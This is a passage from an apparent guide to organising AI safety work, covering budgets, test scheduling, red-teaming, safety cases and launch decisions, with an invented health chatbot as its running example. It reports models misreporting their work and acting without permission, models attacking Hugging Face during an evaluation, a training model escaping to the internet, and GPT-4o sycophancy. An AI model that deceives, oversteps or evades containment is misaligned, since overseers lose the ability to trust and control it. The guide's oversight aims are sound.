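Most leads have to ask for money from someone whose job is to increase profit. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that practitioners have argued for the work by pointing to long-term profit and reputation, customers who ask for safer products, and current or expected regulation. They also try to make the work cheaper. One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that she rarely mentioned "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product.

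Customer demand is probably the most useful of these arguments, because it gives the product manager her own reason to want the test. In some of the reviewed studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. The invented health company sells to hospitals, so its lead could ask two of them to write the emergency test into their contracts, and the product manager would then need a passing result to get paid.

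But a budget meant to protect the company's reputation tends to go to whatever outsiders can see. A web page about patient safety may impress customers as much as a corrected answer about asthma, and it costs less. Studies from 2019 and 2024 describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without addressing the underlying harm. In many other studies, practitioners said that arguments based on profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

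This evidence also comes largely from practitioners' accounts, and it doesn't show that work funded for non-commercial reasons turned out better. A lead who refuses to talk about money may end up with no project. It makes sense to use the business case to get the budget but define the work by the harm it should prevent. For each test, the lead can ask whether the company would still pay for it if nobody outside could learn the result. If not, the money shouldn't come from a product team's budget, which the product manager can cut whenever sales are poor.

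### Reserving machines and naming people

Teams can run such tests on computing power reserved for safety work. The agreement to reserve it should specify whether the share grows as the organisation adds machines, which type of machine it covers, what counts as safety work and who may take the machines back.

A fixed share of computing power suits safety testing badly because demand is uneven. Suppose the health company's tests need 10 machines in a normal week and 60 in the week after each new checkpoint. If the lead reserves 20 all year, half of them will usually be idle, and the team will still be 40 short after each checkpoint. The lead would do better to reserve 10 permanently, with the right to take 50 more for five days after each checkpoint. Other teams can use those 50 the rest of the time, as long as they run only jobs they can stop within an hour.

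A safety team that fears losing its machines may run pointless jobs on them, while a research team may relabel its own experiments as safety work. Executives can also keep refusing requests for extra capacity, as they reportedly did at OpenAI, without recording the effects. The company should therefore record each refusal, with the executive's name and the test that didn't run, and the release assessor should see that list before she judges the model. An executive who knows that a refusal in March may delay his launch in May will consider it more carefully.

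Staffing plans need the same precision. A usable plan for the asthma repair names one engineer for three weeks and two doctors for four days each, with the dates. A promise that "Post-training will support the asthma repair" doesn't commit any particular person. Even when a plan requires names, managers can get round it by naming the newest person on the team or someone who already works full-time on another project. The lead can ask each named person what she has stopped doing to make room. If she has stopped nothing, the company hasn't freed any time for the work. A second person should learn each important test in case the first resigns or falls ill.

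### Safety goals for product teams

A product team has more reason to give up time for safety if its own objectives include a safety goal, such as the ambulance goal that the health company's two managers could share. But any team with a target may learn to pass the test without fixing the problem. For example, the product team might train on the 40 known asthma conversations until the chatbot gets 39 of them right, but when the red team tries 40 new ones, the chatbot might get 27 right. The people who report the score should therefore not benefit from it, and the red team should replace its hidden conversations once the product team has seen them.

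People also tend to stop working once they reach a pass mark. If the goal is 95%, a team can reach it by fixing the easy cases and leaving harder ones, such as the patient who can't finish a sentence. The lead can add a rule that a single failure in the most serious category means the team has missed its goal, whatever its average. A target of fewer reported incidents is worse than no target, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop looking for incidents.

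Some harms are too rare or too vague to measure within a quarter. For these, the goal can be a piece of work, such as two days of unrestricted red teaming on every release candidate. A bored team could waste the two days, so the lead should read what it tried as well as what it found. Documentation targets need a similar check, since people can fill pages with little effort. The lead can check whether a newcomer can run the test from the document.

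### Promotion for failures that never happened

Product staff can show a promotion committee a graph of new users, but the specialist who stopped the asthma answer from reaching patients has nothing similar to show, because the problem never occurred. Ali and colleagues found that people's promotions were likely to depend on the company's headline metrics, so careful work that delayed a launch could damage a career.

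A company can write promotion criteria that accept other evidence. The specialist could show that she described the fault before release and that a colleague reproduced it. She could also point to what changed in the model and to the test that would catch the fault if it returned. Red teamers should get credit for a well-documented finding even if the post-training team never fixes the fault. Engineers who fix a fault should get separate credit.

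People will learn to exploit these criteria as well. They may exaggerate how serious a fault is, or report one weakness as several findings. A reviewer from another team can rate the severity without knowing who found the fault, and can group findings that have the same cause. Some people may hold back a discovery until just before launch, when catching it looks more impressive, so the committee should check when the first sign appeared and give more credit for early warnings. It is hardest to reward someone who talks a team out of a dangerous feature at the first design meeting, because the fault never existed. The rejected design can serve as evidence if someone has kept it.

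The committee also has to decide how to treat false alarms. Suppose a specialist delays a launch by a week, at a cost of $100,000, because she sees a one-in-five chance of a fault that would cost $2 million. The delay is worthwhile because it avoids an average loss of $400,000. But four times out of five there will be no fault, and she will appear to have delayed the launch for nothing. If the committee counts only confirmed faults, she will learn to raise concerns only when she is certain.

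The committee should judge her warnings on the evidence she had at the time. This standard could also protect someone who raises alarms carelessly, so the committee should also compare her estimates with what happened over several years. One year is too short because, even if her one-in-five estimates are exactly right and the cases are independent, there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that ten warnings in a row will all be false alarms.

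## Fitting safety work into the training and release schedule

Even a red team with enough people and machines can't test a model before it exists. If training finishes late and the launch date doesn't change, the company usually shortens testing to make up the lost time.

The technical lead can anticipate this by planning backwards from the launch date. To find the last day the final checkpoint can arrive, she subtracts the time each step needs. The table shows this calculation for the invented health company, with illustrative figures in working days.

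| Step | Length | Latest start before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 3 days | 3 days |
| Retesting | 5 days | 8 days |
| Fixes | 5 days | 13 days |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 days | 23 days |
| Automated evaluations | 5 days | 28 days |

The research engineers therefore have to deliver the final checkpoint 28 working days before launch, which allows for only one round of repairs. If retesting shows that the asthma answer is still wrong, another round of fixes and retesting takes ten more days. If there is a 30% chance of that, the average delay is three days, but a three-day reserve would be of little use because the launch will be delayed by either ten days or none. It is better to agree in advance what happens to the launch if the first repair fails.

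### What can start before the final checkpoint

Testers can use any older model to check whether their scripts run and whether the doctors who grade the answers agree with each other. They can also start testing for dangerous knowledge on an early checkpoint. If that checkpoint can already give useful help with a weapon, the final model probably can too, and the company has gained weeks to prepare safeguards. If it can't, later training may still add the ability.

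Tests of how the model treats people, such as whether it tells an asthma patient to go to hospital, have to wait for a checkpoint that has gone through most of its post-training. Tests of the filters need the final model and the final filters together.

Failures in earlier products are a good source of tests that teams can prepare before training begins. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had turned failures seen in real use into evaluations, and that improving on them led to safer behaviour after deployment. This is the company's own finding, but other teams can copy the method with little effort.

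A late change to the model can invalidate earlier results, even if engineers intended it as an improvement. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra soon after GPT-6 Astra, but shelved it in September 2026. Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the newer model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking the user's permission. Anyone relying on the older model's results would have missed both faults.

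Repeating every test after every change would make most launch dates impossible to meet, so the lead and the release assessor can agree before testing starts which changes invalidate which results. If the health company adds a sentence to the system prompt, it might repeat only the automated evaluations. If it trains the model further, it should also repeat the red team's most successful attacks. If it connects the chatbot to the appointment system, the red team has to start again even though the model hasn't changed, because a wrong answer can now lead to a wrong booking.

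Each result should list the exact versions of the model, system prompt and filters that produced it, so that the assessor can compare them with the versions about to reach patients. After an agreed freeze date, nobody should change the model, prompt or filters without telling her.

### When the checkpoint arrives ten days late

Suppose the final checkpoint arrives ten working days late and the company has already promised the hospitals a date. The team then has 18 working days to do 28 days of work.

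| Plan | Working days after delivery | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Move the date and test as planned | 28 | Two weeks of use, and some of the hospitals' goodwill |
| Run automated evaluations and red-teaming together | 23 | The red team starts without the automated results |
| Do that, and start fixes halfway through red-teaming | 18 | Late findings get little or no repair time |
| Narrow the release, halve the red-teaming and run the automated evaluations alongside it | 18 | Most of the intended users or features wait |
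| Red-team the previous checkpoint during the delay, then spend five days on the final one alongside the automated evaluations | 18 | The red team may miss faults that only the final checkpoint has |
| Cut red-teaming and record the gap | 18 | Nobody looks for faults that the automated tests don't cover |
| Cut fixes and retesting and record the gap | 18 | The company can find faults but has no time to repair them |

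Five of the seven plans fit the calendar, so a manager who looks only at the dates could choose any of those five. The worst of them is the plan that cuts fixes and retesting. The company would spend ten days on red-teaming, and if the red team found a serious fault, the company would have to delay anyway or launch with the fault.

If fixes started early, the red team would work on days 1 to 10 and the engineers on days 6 to 10. The red team would spend the second week attacking a version that the engineers were already replacing, and there would be no time left to repair a fault found on day 10.

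A narrower release justifies skipping tests only if it removes the harms those tests were meant to find. If the company releases the chatbot to 1,000 patients instead of 100,000, fewer people can get hurt, but each asthma patient is just as likely to receive the dangerous answer. If nurses read every answer before a patient sees it, the risk to each patient should fall too, but the company would then have to test whether busy nurses notice the bad answers.

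The best use of the delay is probably to have the red team attack the previous checkpoint. This works if the two checkpoints are similar, so the research engineers should write down what has changed before anyone relies on the results. If a lot has changed, a company whose chatbot can kill someone should postpone the release. The hospitals can estimate how a two-week delay would affect them, but nobody knows what the missing tests would have found.

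Sometimes the chief executive will insist on the launch date anyway. The record should then name the missing test, the person who accepted the gap, the precaution in place until the test runs, and the date it will run, because without a date it may never happen. For example, the medical director might accept that the red team will finish ten days after launch, on condition that the chatbot passes every message about breathing to a nurse.

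### Reports of shortened testing

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is the best-documented case of compressed testing. A Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal reported that testers fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Three people said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

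An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners". She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams and said the company would allow more time in future. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed".

His account also describes how to prepare for a short testing period. In April he agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team spent the weeks before launch on dry runs. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The fallback is worth copying because it lets a company keep its launch date without releasing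 an untested model, but it only works if the product team would accept the older version.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days rather than months to evaluate new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. After the release, METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time".

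OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. A machine can take an hour to repeat a test that takes a person a week, so fewer days don't always mean less testing. But automation mainly speeds up tests that people have already designed, and the discovery after two months suggests that people need time to find dangers they weren't expecting.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier checkpoints than the ones it released. The company said the versions were "basically identical". Outsiders could check this only by comparing both versions' results on the same tests. Neither newspaper linked the shorter testing to harm from a released model, so their reports are evidence only of hurried work.

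By late 2026, some outside evaluators had more time. Apollo's four months at OpenAI include access to selected training checkpoints and unreleased models, as well as public ones, according to thezvi. With several checkpoints, Apollo may be able to tell when in training a model began to misbehave, which nobody can learn from the final version alone. But OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, customers can move on to a newer model before a four-month assessment is finished.

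### Checks before and during training

A test before release protects customers, but a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. UK government guidance from 2023 warned that new risks could appear during development, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that companies' policies typically called for evaluations during training as well as before and after release. The strictest requirements often came later in the process. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before release for models at the High danger level, but required them during development only for models at the Critical level.

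In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in the company's network settings to get limited access to the internet. A launch review could not have prevented either incident.

Smaller companies can have the same problem. Suppose the health company trains its chatbot to book appointments and mistakenly connects the training environment to the hospitals' real booking system. The model makes 300 bookings during training, and real patients lose their places. Someone should have checked that connection before training started.

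OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet trust the model to behave. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access. As a model gets wider access, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour.

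These checks take time and machines away from other work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. The company also said that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays". When it moved paused work into the newly secured systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment. Other companies should do the same, because stopping safety tests during a pause delays the evidence they need to end the pause.

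After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. If the launch date doesn't move after a pause like this, the lost time will probably come out of final testing, and the company will test a model less thoroughly because it misbehaved in training. Before training starts, the lead should get agreement that any safety pause delays the launch by at least as many days.

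### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

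The fullest account of the procedure outside OpenAI's own post is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, which says it applies before a run starts as well as before it continues. The case has to cover three subjects:

- **Alignment:** the training should not reward bad behaviour. People and AI agents check the data and tasks for loopholes that would let a model score well without doing the work.
- **Containment:** the model should not be able to leave its test environment. Red teams attack the environment repeatedly, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that they can use checkpoints from the training runs as attackers, after a safety analysis.
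- **Monitoring:** the company should catch known kinds of misbehaviour as they happen. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Another staff member then looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate view of the risk. The training team has to answer it. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are responsible for the case, and this counts in their performance reviews. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company has to start its plan for pausing every affected run.

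The lead has to schedule time for all this. If the dissent report's author receives the case the evening before the machines become free, she will have time for little more than superficial corrections. With a week, she could spend three days on the report and the training team would have two days to answer it.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should also be able to trace everything they used a misaligned model for, including writing training data or grading other models' answers. Misalignment in one model could therefore force the company to repeat part of another's training and upset that model's schedule.

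The proposal covers reinforcement learning, but not use inside the company or release to customers. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. By November the company had introduced them into its own process and said its new requirements were slowing releases.

It is also hard to make a safety case for a training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment. An aircraft maker can argue that a finished design is safe, but training changes the model after the leaders have approved the case, so the evidence has to come from earlier checkpoints or smaller models. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Studying smaller runs helps only if the larger model behaves like the smaller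 ones, and OpenAI expects new complexity at each level of capability.

The vetoes may also be less independent than they look, because Jain might have to stop a run that her own manager wants. The blogger thezvi would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too. He also thinks a model's attempt to do something forbidden should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Under that rule, a company would investigate near misses while it still had time to change the training.

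Companies also worry about losing ground if they pause alone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later proposed common standards under which every developer would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a set level of capability. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that OpenAI would set those levels partly by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal also didn't specify who would enforce the limits.

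### Signs that a schedule is failing

An evaluation that finishes after the communications team has written the announcement is too late to have much influence. The lead can check for this by comparing the date of the announcement's first complete draft with the date of the last test result. She should also ask when the red team first heard the launch date, since red teamers often say in interviews that companies bring them in late.

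Comparing the planned and actual lengths of testing over several launches shows whether the problem is getting worse. If the health company planned 28 days each time but used 26, then 22, then 17, its managers are treating the testing period as spare time. If the same gap appears in the records of two launches in a row, the company has dropped that test without deciding to.

Some signs are visible only in the test reports. The checkpoint named in the report may not be the one about to ship, or the engineers may have made a change they considered small after retesting, without asking anyone whether it mattered. A dissent report dated the same day as the approval probably had no effect on it. The lead can also ask the product manager what would happen if the last test failed tomorrow. If there is no tested older version and no later date that the hospitals would accept, the company has in effect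 already decided to launch.

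## Running red teams and getting their findings fixed

The health company's red team has ten working days, in which it can try only a tiny fraction of what patients might type. Its leader has to choose what to look for, then make sure each problem the team finds gets fixed. Getting problems fixed is harder, because red teamers can rarely change the model themselves.

### Choosing the harms and the testers

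Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on more than 80 operations by the company's AI red team. Its first lesson is to begin with what a system can do and where people will use it, then work back from the possible harm. Testers who begin with a favourite attack may find something that hurts nobody. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, where a mistake would do far more damage.

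A useful target names a person and a harm, such as "a father asks at night about his baby's fever and waits too long". Testers can plan conversations around it, and the release assessor can check afterwards whether anyone tried them. With a target like "test medical safety", testers don't know where to start or when they have done enough. The assessor also needs a list of what the team left out. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) argues that companies come close to "security theater" when they present red teaming as a cure for every risk, and it offers a bank of questions for planning these exercises.

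The choice of testers depends on the targets. A doctor will recognise bad advice about a fever, but a parent may know better how a frightened person describes one. Microsoft's red team includes neuroscientists, linguists, cybersecurity specialists, military veterans and a former prisoner, and its members speak 17 languages, according to El País' *Neurocientíficos, militares y hasta un preso* (2026). A small company that can't hire all these people can still borrow a specialist, such as a nurse, for two days.

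### Recording, rating and assigning a finding

Suppose a tester reports only that "the chatbot told an asthma patient to wait". An engineer tries the question once, gets a good answer and closes the report. Because models don't always answer the same way, the report should give the number of attempts and failures, along with the whole conversation and the exact versions tested. It should also explain why the answer is dangerous, in words an engineer can follow. Someone other than the tester should then reproduce the failure while the tester is still available to help.

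The form also needs space for doubts that a tester can't yet illustrate with an example, such as the ones some of OpenAI's expert testers had about a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

The company should rate how bad a harm would be separately from how often users will encounter it. The red team got the dangerous asthma answer in nine of 40 conversations, but it chose difficult conversations on purpose, so the figure doesn't mean that 22.5% of asthma patients would get that answer. If a rater guesses severity and frequency and multiplies them, a rare fatal answer can get the same score as a common annoyance. A simple safeguard is to rate any answer that could kill someone as severe, however rare it seems.

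Two people should rate the severity of each finding without knowing how long the repair will take, since people are tempted to call a fault moderate if fixing it would take three weeks. The two raters will sometimes honestly disagree. Microsoft's red team found that harms such as biased or upsetting answers are harder to reproduce and measure than ordinary security holes. At the health company, the medical director could settle any disagreement the same day.

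Findings easily get lost when the red team sends its report to whole departments and each leaves the repair to the others. Each finding needs one named engineer and a repair date, and that engineer should stay responsible until someone else accepts the finding. If the company decides not to repair a fault, the person who approves launches should sign that decision and set a date to review it.

### Repairing, retesting and keeping the test

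The engineer working on the four-day filter could mark the asthma finding as fixed, even though the filter missed three of the nine dangerous conversations. The lead can prevent this by recording the filter and the model repair as separate tasks, so that finishing the filter doesn't close the repair task.

The red team should retest the version about to ship, and this takes more attempts than people often expect. If the fault still appears in 22.5% of these conversations, there is about an 8% chance (0.775¹⁰) that ten in a row will pass by luck. Forty conversations without a failure make it very unlikely that the rate is unchanged, but at 95% confidence it could still be as high as about 7%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 conversations without a failure. These figures assume that the conversations are similar in difficulty and that one result doesn't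 affect another.

Once the repair passes, the finding should become a permanent evaluation with an owner and a rule for what counts as a failure. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes two tools for this kind of work. ASSERT turns written policies for AI agents into repeatable tests, and RAMPART repeatedly checks whether a system still meets defined safety and security claims.

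A permanent test also preserves somebody's opinion of what is harmful. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on 22 interviews about how practitioners build red-teaming datasets, concludes that practitioners partly define harm as they write and select examples. It recommends bringing in specialists to define harms and testing whole interactions rather than single questions and answers. For the asthma test, a doctor should write the failure rule and review it when medical advice changes. The test should also let the patient get worse over several messages, because a chatbot that handles the first message well may still miss the emergency in the fourth.

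### What red teamers in China described

Few studies look at how companies organise this work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems or worked closely with red teamers. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions, and their counts cover only the other 15.

Red teaming typically came late. Eleven participants described testing that began after the company had built the product, and four described testing that began just before release. By then, fixing a fault in the basic design is expensive, so a red team that finds one causes trouble for everybody else. On one project, testers showed that they could interrupt the sensors of an AI weather-prediction system, and the defenders could not fix the weakness. Managers, who had considered promoting some of the team's earlier work on social media, ordered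 the attacks to stop.

Another tester said that on the fifth day his boss hinted the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. A manager who drops such a hint never has to suppress a finding, because the testers stop looking. This is hard to detect from the records, so the lead should ask testers privately which lines of attack they gave up and why. Junior testers also find it harder to resist pressure. One red team had six junior members facing 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another consisted of four part-time interns.

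Keyword lists narrowed the search further. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. At a social media company, four testers divided up a list and discussed only the words on it. The chatbot's advice that an asthma patient rest until tomorrow contains no sensitive terms, so it would pass such a test.

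An engineer at an online retailer explained why a company might be satisfied with such tests. Her employer aimed to be "the second least" compliant company in the industry, because regulators would probably look at somebody else first.

One manager told testers not to use any strategy already described online, because the engineers would already have defended against it. This is a bad rule because an updated model can fail on a prompt that the previous version handled well. A better approach is to have software repeat the old attacks so that testers can look for new ones.

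Eleven of the 15 participants had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, and some called the available tools inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

The sample limits how far these findings apply. Ren and colleagues recruited people through social networks and then through the participants' own contacts, which tends to bring in people with similar experiences. Only two of the 15 participants were women, the average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. Five were university researchers, who may never have had to argue with a product manager. Government keyword lists may also matter less in other countries. But the mostly US-based ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues also complained about the late start.

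### What automation has changed

Microsoft was releasing so many AI products that testing them entirely by hand had become impractical, a problem most of these testers didn't have. Its red team therefore built its own automation tool, PyRIT, and later gave it away. When the team tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used PyRIT to generate more than two million conversations in which one model tried to trick another, El País reports.

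With that many conversations, somebody has to decide which ones matter. If software flags only one in a thousand of two million, a person who spends five minutes on each of the 2,000 flagged conversations needs about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Many will show the same fault in different words. Automation therefore saves the most time when the team also has people to group the results, check samples of what the software passed and write up the faults.

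Microsoft says it still relies on human judgement in three areas. Specialist subjects such as medicine need experts, and people have to judge what counts as harm in different languages and cultures. People also have to judge how an answer would affect someone emotionally, since a model can pass every automated test and still disturb a user.

Microsoft's red team leader, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, told El País that no high-risk system is released without independent testing, and that serious unresolved risks hold up a launch. The company doesn't disclose how big the team is or whether it has ever stopped a product.

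Microsoft says its AI red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The periods overlap by only six months, and one operation can cover several products. But with roughly 25 reviews for every operation, most of these products and features probably reached users without a red-team operation of their own. That may be reasonable for minor features, but it means that whoever classifies products as high-risk largely determines which ones the red team doesn't test.

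### Internal and external testers

Internal testers know how the filters work, which faults the company has already fixed and whom to contact when a fix stalls. But they can start to think like the developers they work with. One participant told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults in the same ways the developers did, and run into the defences those developers prepared.

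External testers bring a fresh perspective, and sometimes knowledge that no company could keep on staff. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced an alliance to bring in outside help. The company funded 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join tests that require knowledge of a particular language or field. According to the post, outside expertise is now essential in many cases.

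The gifts are fairly small. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU (2026) reports the same sum for its own lab. If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000, about what OpenAI has offered a single healthcare product manager. The money comes without conditions, which protects the labs' independence but also means they don't have to test anything for Microsoft.

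Outside red teamers can spend their first days learning how a system works and reporting faults the company already knows about. The lead can reduce the wasted time by giving them working access and a short briefing on the first morning, while holding back the list of known faults until they have searched on their own for a week. Their contract may also end before the retest, so an employee should follow up their findings after they leave.

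Outside experts can't replace ordinary users, either. A participant in the Chinese study worked on a therapy chatbot that psychologists had advised on. The psychologists' standard questionnaires worked in a clinic, but users found them confusing or tiresome when a chatbot asked the questions, so the team had to shorten them.

### Estimating what both teams missed

If an internal and an external team search separately, the lead can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

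Suppose the health company's internal team finds 30 faults and an external team finds 24, with 12 in common. The external team has found 12 of the internal team's 30 faults, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the faults in the chatbot, its 24 findings suggest a total of 24 / 0.4 = 60. In general:

estimated total = (first team's findings × second team's findings) / findings in common

The estimated total here is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60 faults. The teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different faults between them, so an estimated 18 have yet to be found.

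The formula assumes that a fault one team has found is no easier than average for the other team to find. But both teams have probably read the same papers and worry about the same harms. Suppose the chatbot has 100 faults, and 40 of them come up only when patients write in a mixture of two languages, which neither team tries. Of the other 60, the internal team finds half and the external team finds 40%, independently of each other. On average, they find 30 and 24 faults, with 12 in common, as before. The formula still gives a total of 60, which implies that 18 faults are undiscovered, when the actual number is 58.

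When the teams share habits, they find many of the same faults and miss many of the same ones, so their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low. If the lead tells the teams to divide the topics between them, their findings overlap less regardless of how many faults remain hidden, and the estimate is too high.

Small numbers make the estimate less reliable. With 15 faults in common it would be 48, and with nine it would be 80. The count also depends on someone's judgement of whether bad advice about asthma and bad advice about an allergic reaction are the same fault. Estimates for severe faults alone are even less reliable. If the teams find seven and six severe faults with three in common, the formula gives 14, but with two in common it gives 21.

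A high estimate is a good reason to keep testing, but the release assessor shouldn't accept a low one as a reason to stop, because it is poor evidence that the chatbot is safe. She would learn more by asking for a third group of testers who differ from the first two, such as patients who speak little English.

### Measuring whether findings lead to repairs

Counting faults rewards a red team for finding many small ones and doesn't measure whether faults get fixed. The lead can instead track the findings through each stage. In this illustration, ten of the two teams' 42 findings are severe.

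| Stage reached before launch | All findings | Severe findings |
|---|---|---|
| Tester reported it | 42 | 10 |
| Someone else reproduced it | 36 | 9 |
| A named engineer accepted it, with a date | 29 | 9 |
| Engineers made a repair | 20 | 8 |
| Repair passed a retest on the launch version | 13 | 6 |
| Red team added a permanent evaluation | 7 | 4 |

Engineers had repaired eight of the ten severe faults, but only six of the repairs passed a retest on the version patients will use. The product manager could truthfully report that 80% were repaired, but the figure that matters most for the launch is 60%. The person approving the launch should also get a list naming the other four faults, because a percentage alone doesn't show that one of them is the asthma answer.

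People can improve this measure without repairing anything. If they downgrade two of the unresolved faults to moderate, six out of ten becomes six out of eight, or 75%. The lead should keep the original rating in the calculation and show later changes separately. She can also track how many days pass before an engineer accepts a severe finding, and how many repaired faults return in a later checkpoint. If users report a severe fault after release, she should check whether the red team looked for it and, if so, whether they missed it or reported it to someone who did nothing.

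### Protecting the people who do the testing

A red teamer testing how the chatbot treats a suicidal patient has to write as one, possibly for days. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that acting out harm can affect people differently from viewing it, as content moderators do. They cite an experiment in which participants gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

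Red teamers in earlier research and press reports described guilt, nightmares, poor sleep and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In one study that Pendse and colleagues review, testers felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. But red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Nobody knows how common serious distress is, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the question.

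Employers can warn people what a test will involve, let them choose topics or opt out, and pay for breaks. Pendse and colleagues add ideas from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Testers can use a separate account for the role they play and meet afterwards to discuss how the work felt as well as what worked. Managers can vary assignments and provide support staff who understand red teaming. This support should also cover contractors, who may have no health cover through their work. These suggestions come from other professions rather than trials with red teamers, but most are cheap enough to try without stronger evidence.

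When testers opt out of distressing work, the burden can shift to someone else. A woman interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that after some men found testing AI-generated pornography distressing, managers gradually reassigned it from men to women, whom they considered more "stable". Most companies in the study offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said his team had to look after its own mental health.

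The lead should track who does the most distressing work and limit everyone's hours on it. If the health company needs 40 hours of conversations about suicide, four testers could each do ten hours over two weeks and spend the rest of their time on billing or appointments. This means training more people, but it also means someone else can reproduce a finding when the original tester is ill. Opting out shouldn't count against anyone in a performance review, and the lead should say so before assigning the work, because few people will ask to opt out once they have started.

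## Making the launch decision when the evidence conflicts

Most faults that a red team brings to a launch review come with a transcript and a failure count. But an experienced tester may have neither and still find a new version worse, without being able to explain why, even though nearly every score has gone up. OpenAI had conflicting evidence like this in April 2025, launched the model anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. It then published an unusually detailed account of the decision.

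### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to it in about a year. Engineers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the result.

The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Engineers also added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked helpful by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

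Before launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also asked experienced staff to spend time talking to the model, which it informally called "vibe checks", and some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

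OpenAI had no launch evaluation that could have settled the matter. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. A model that flatters ordinary users can pass all of them. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches.

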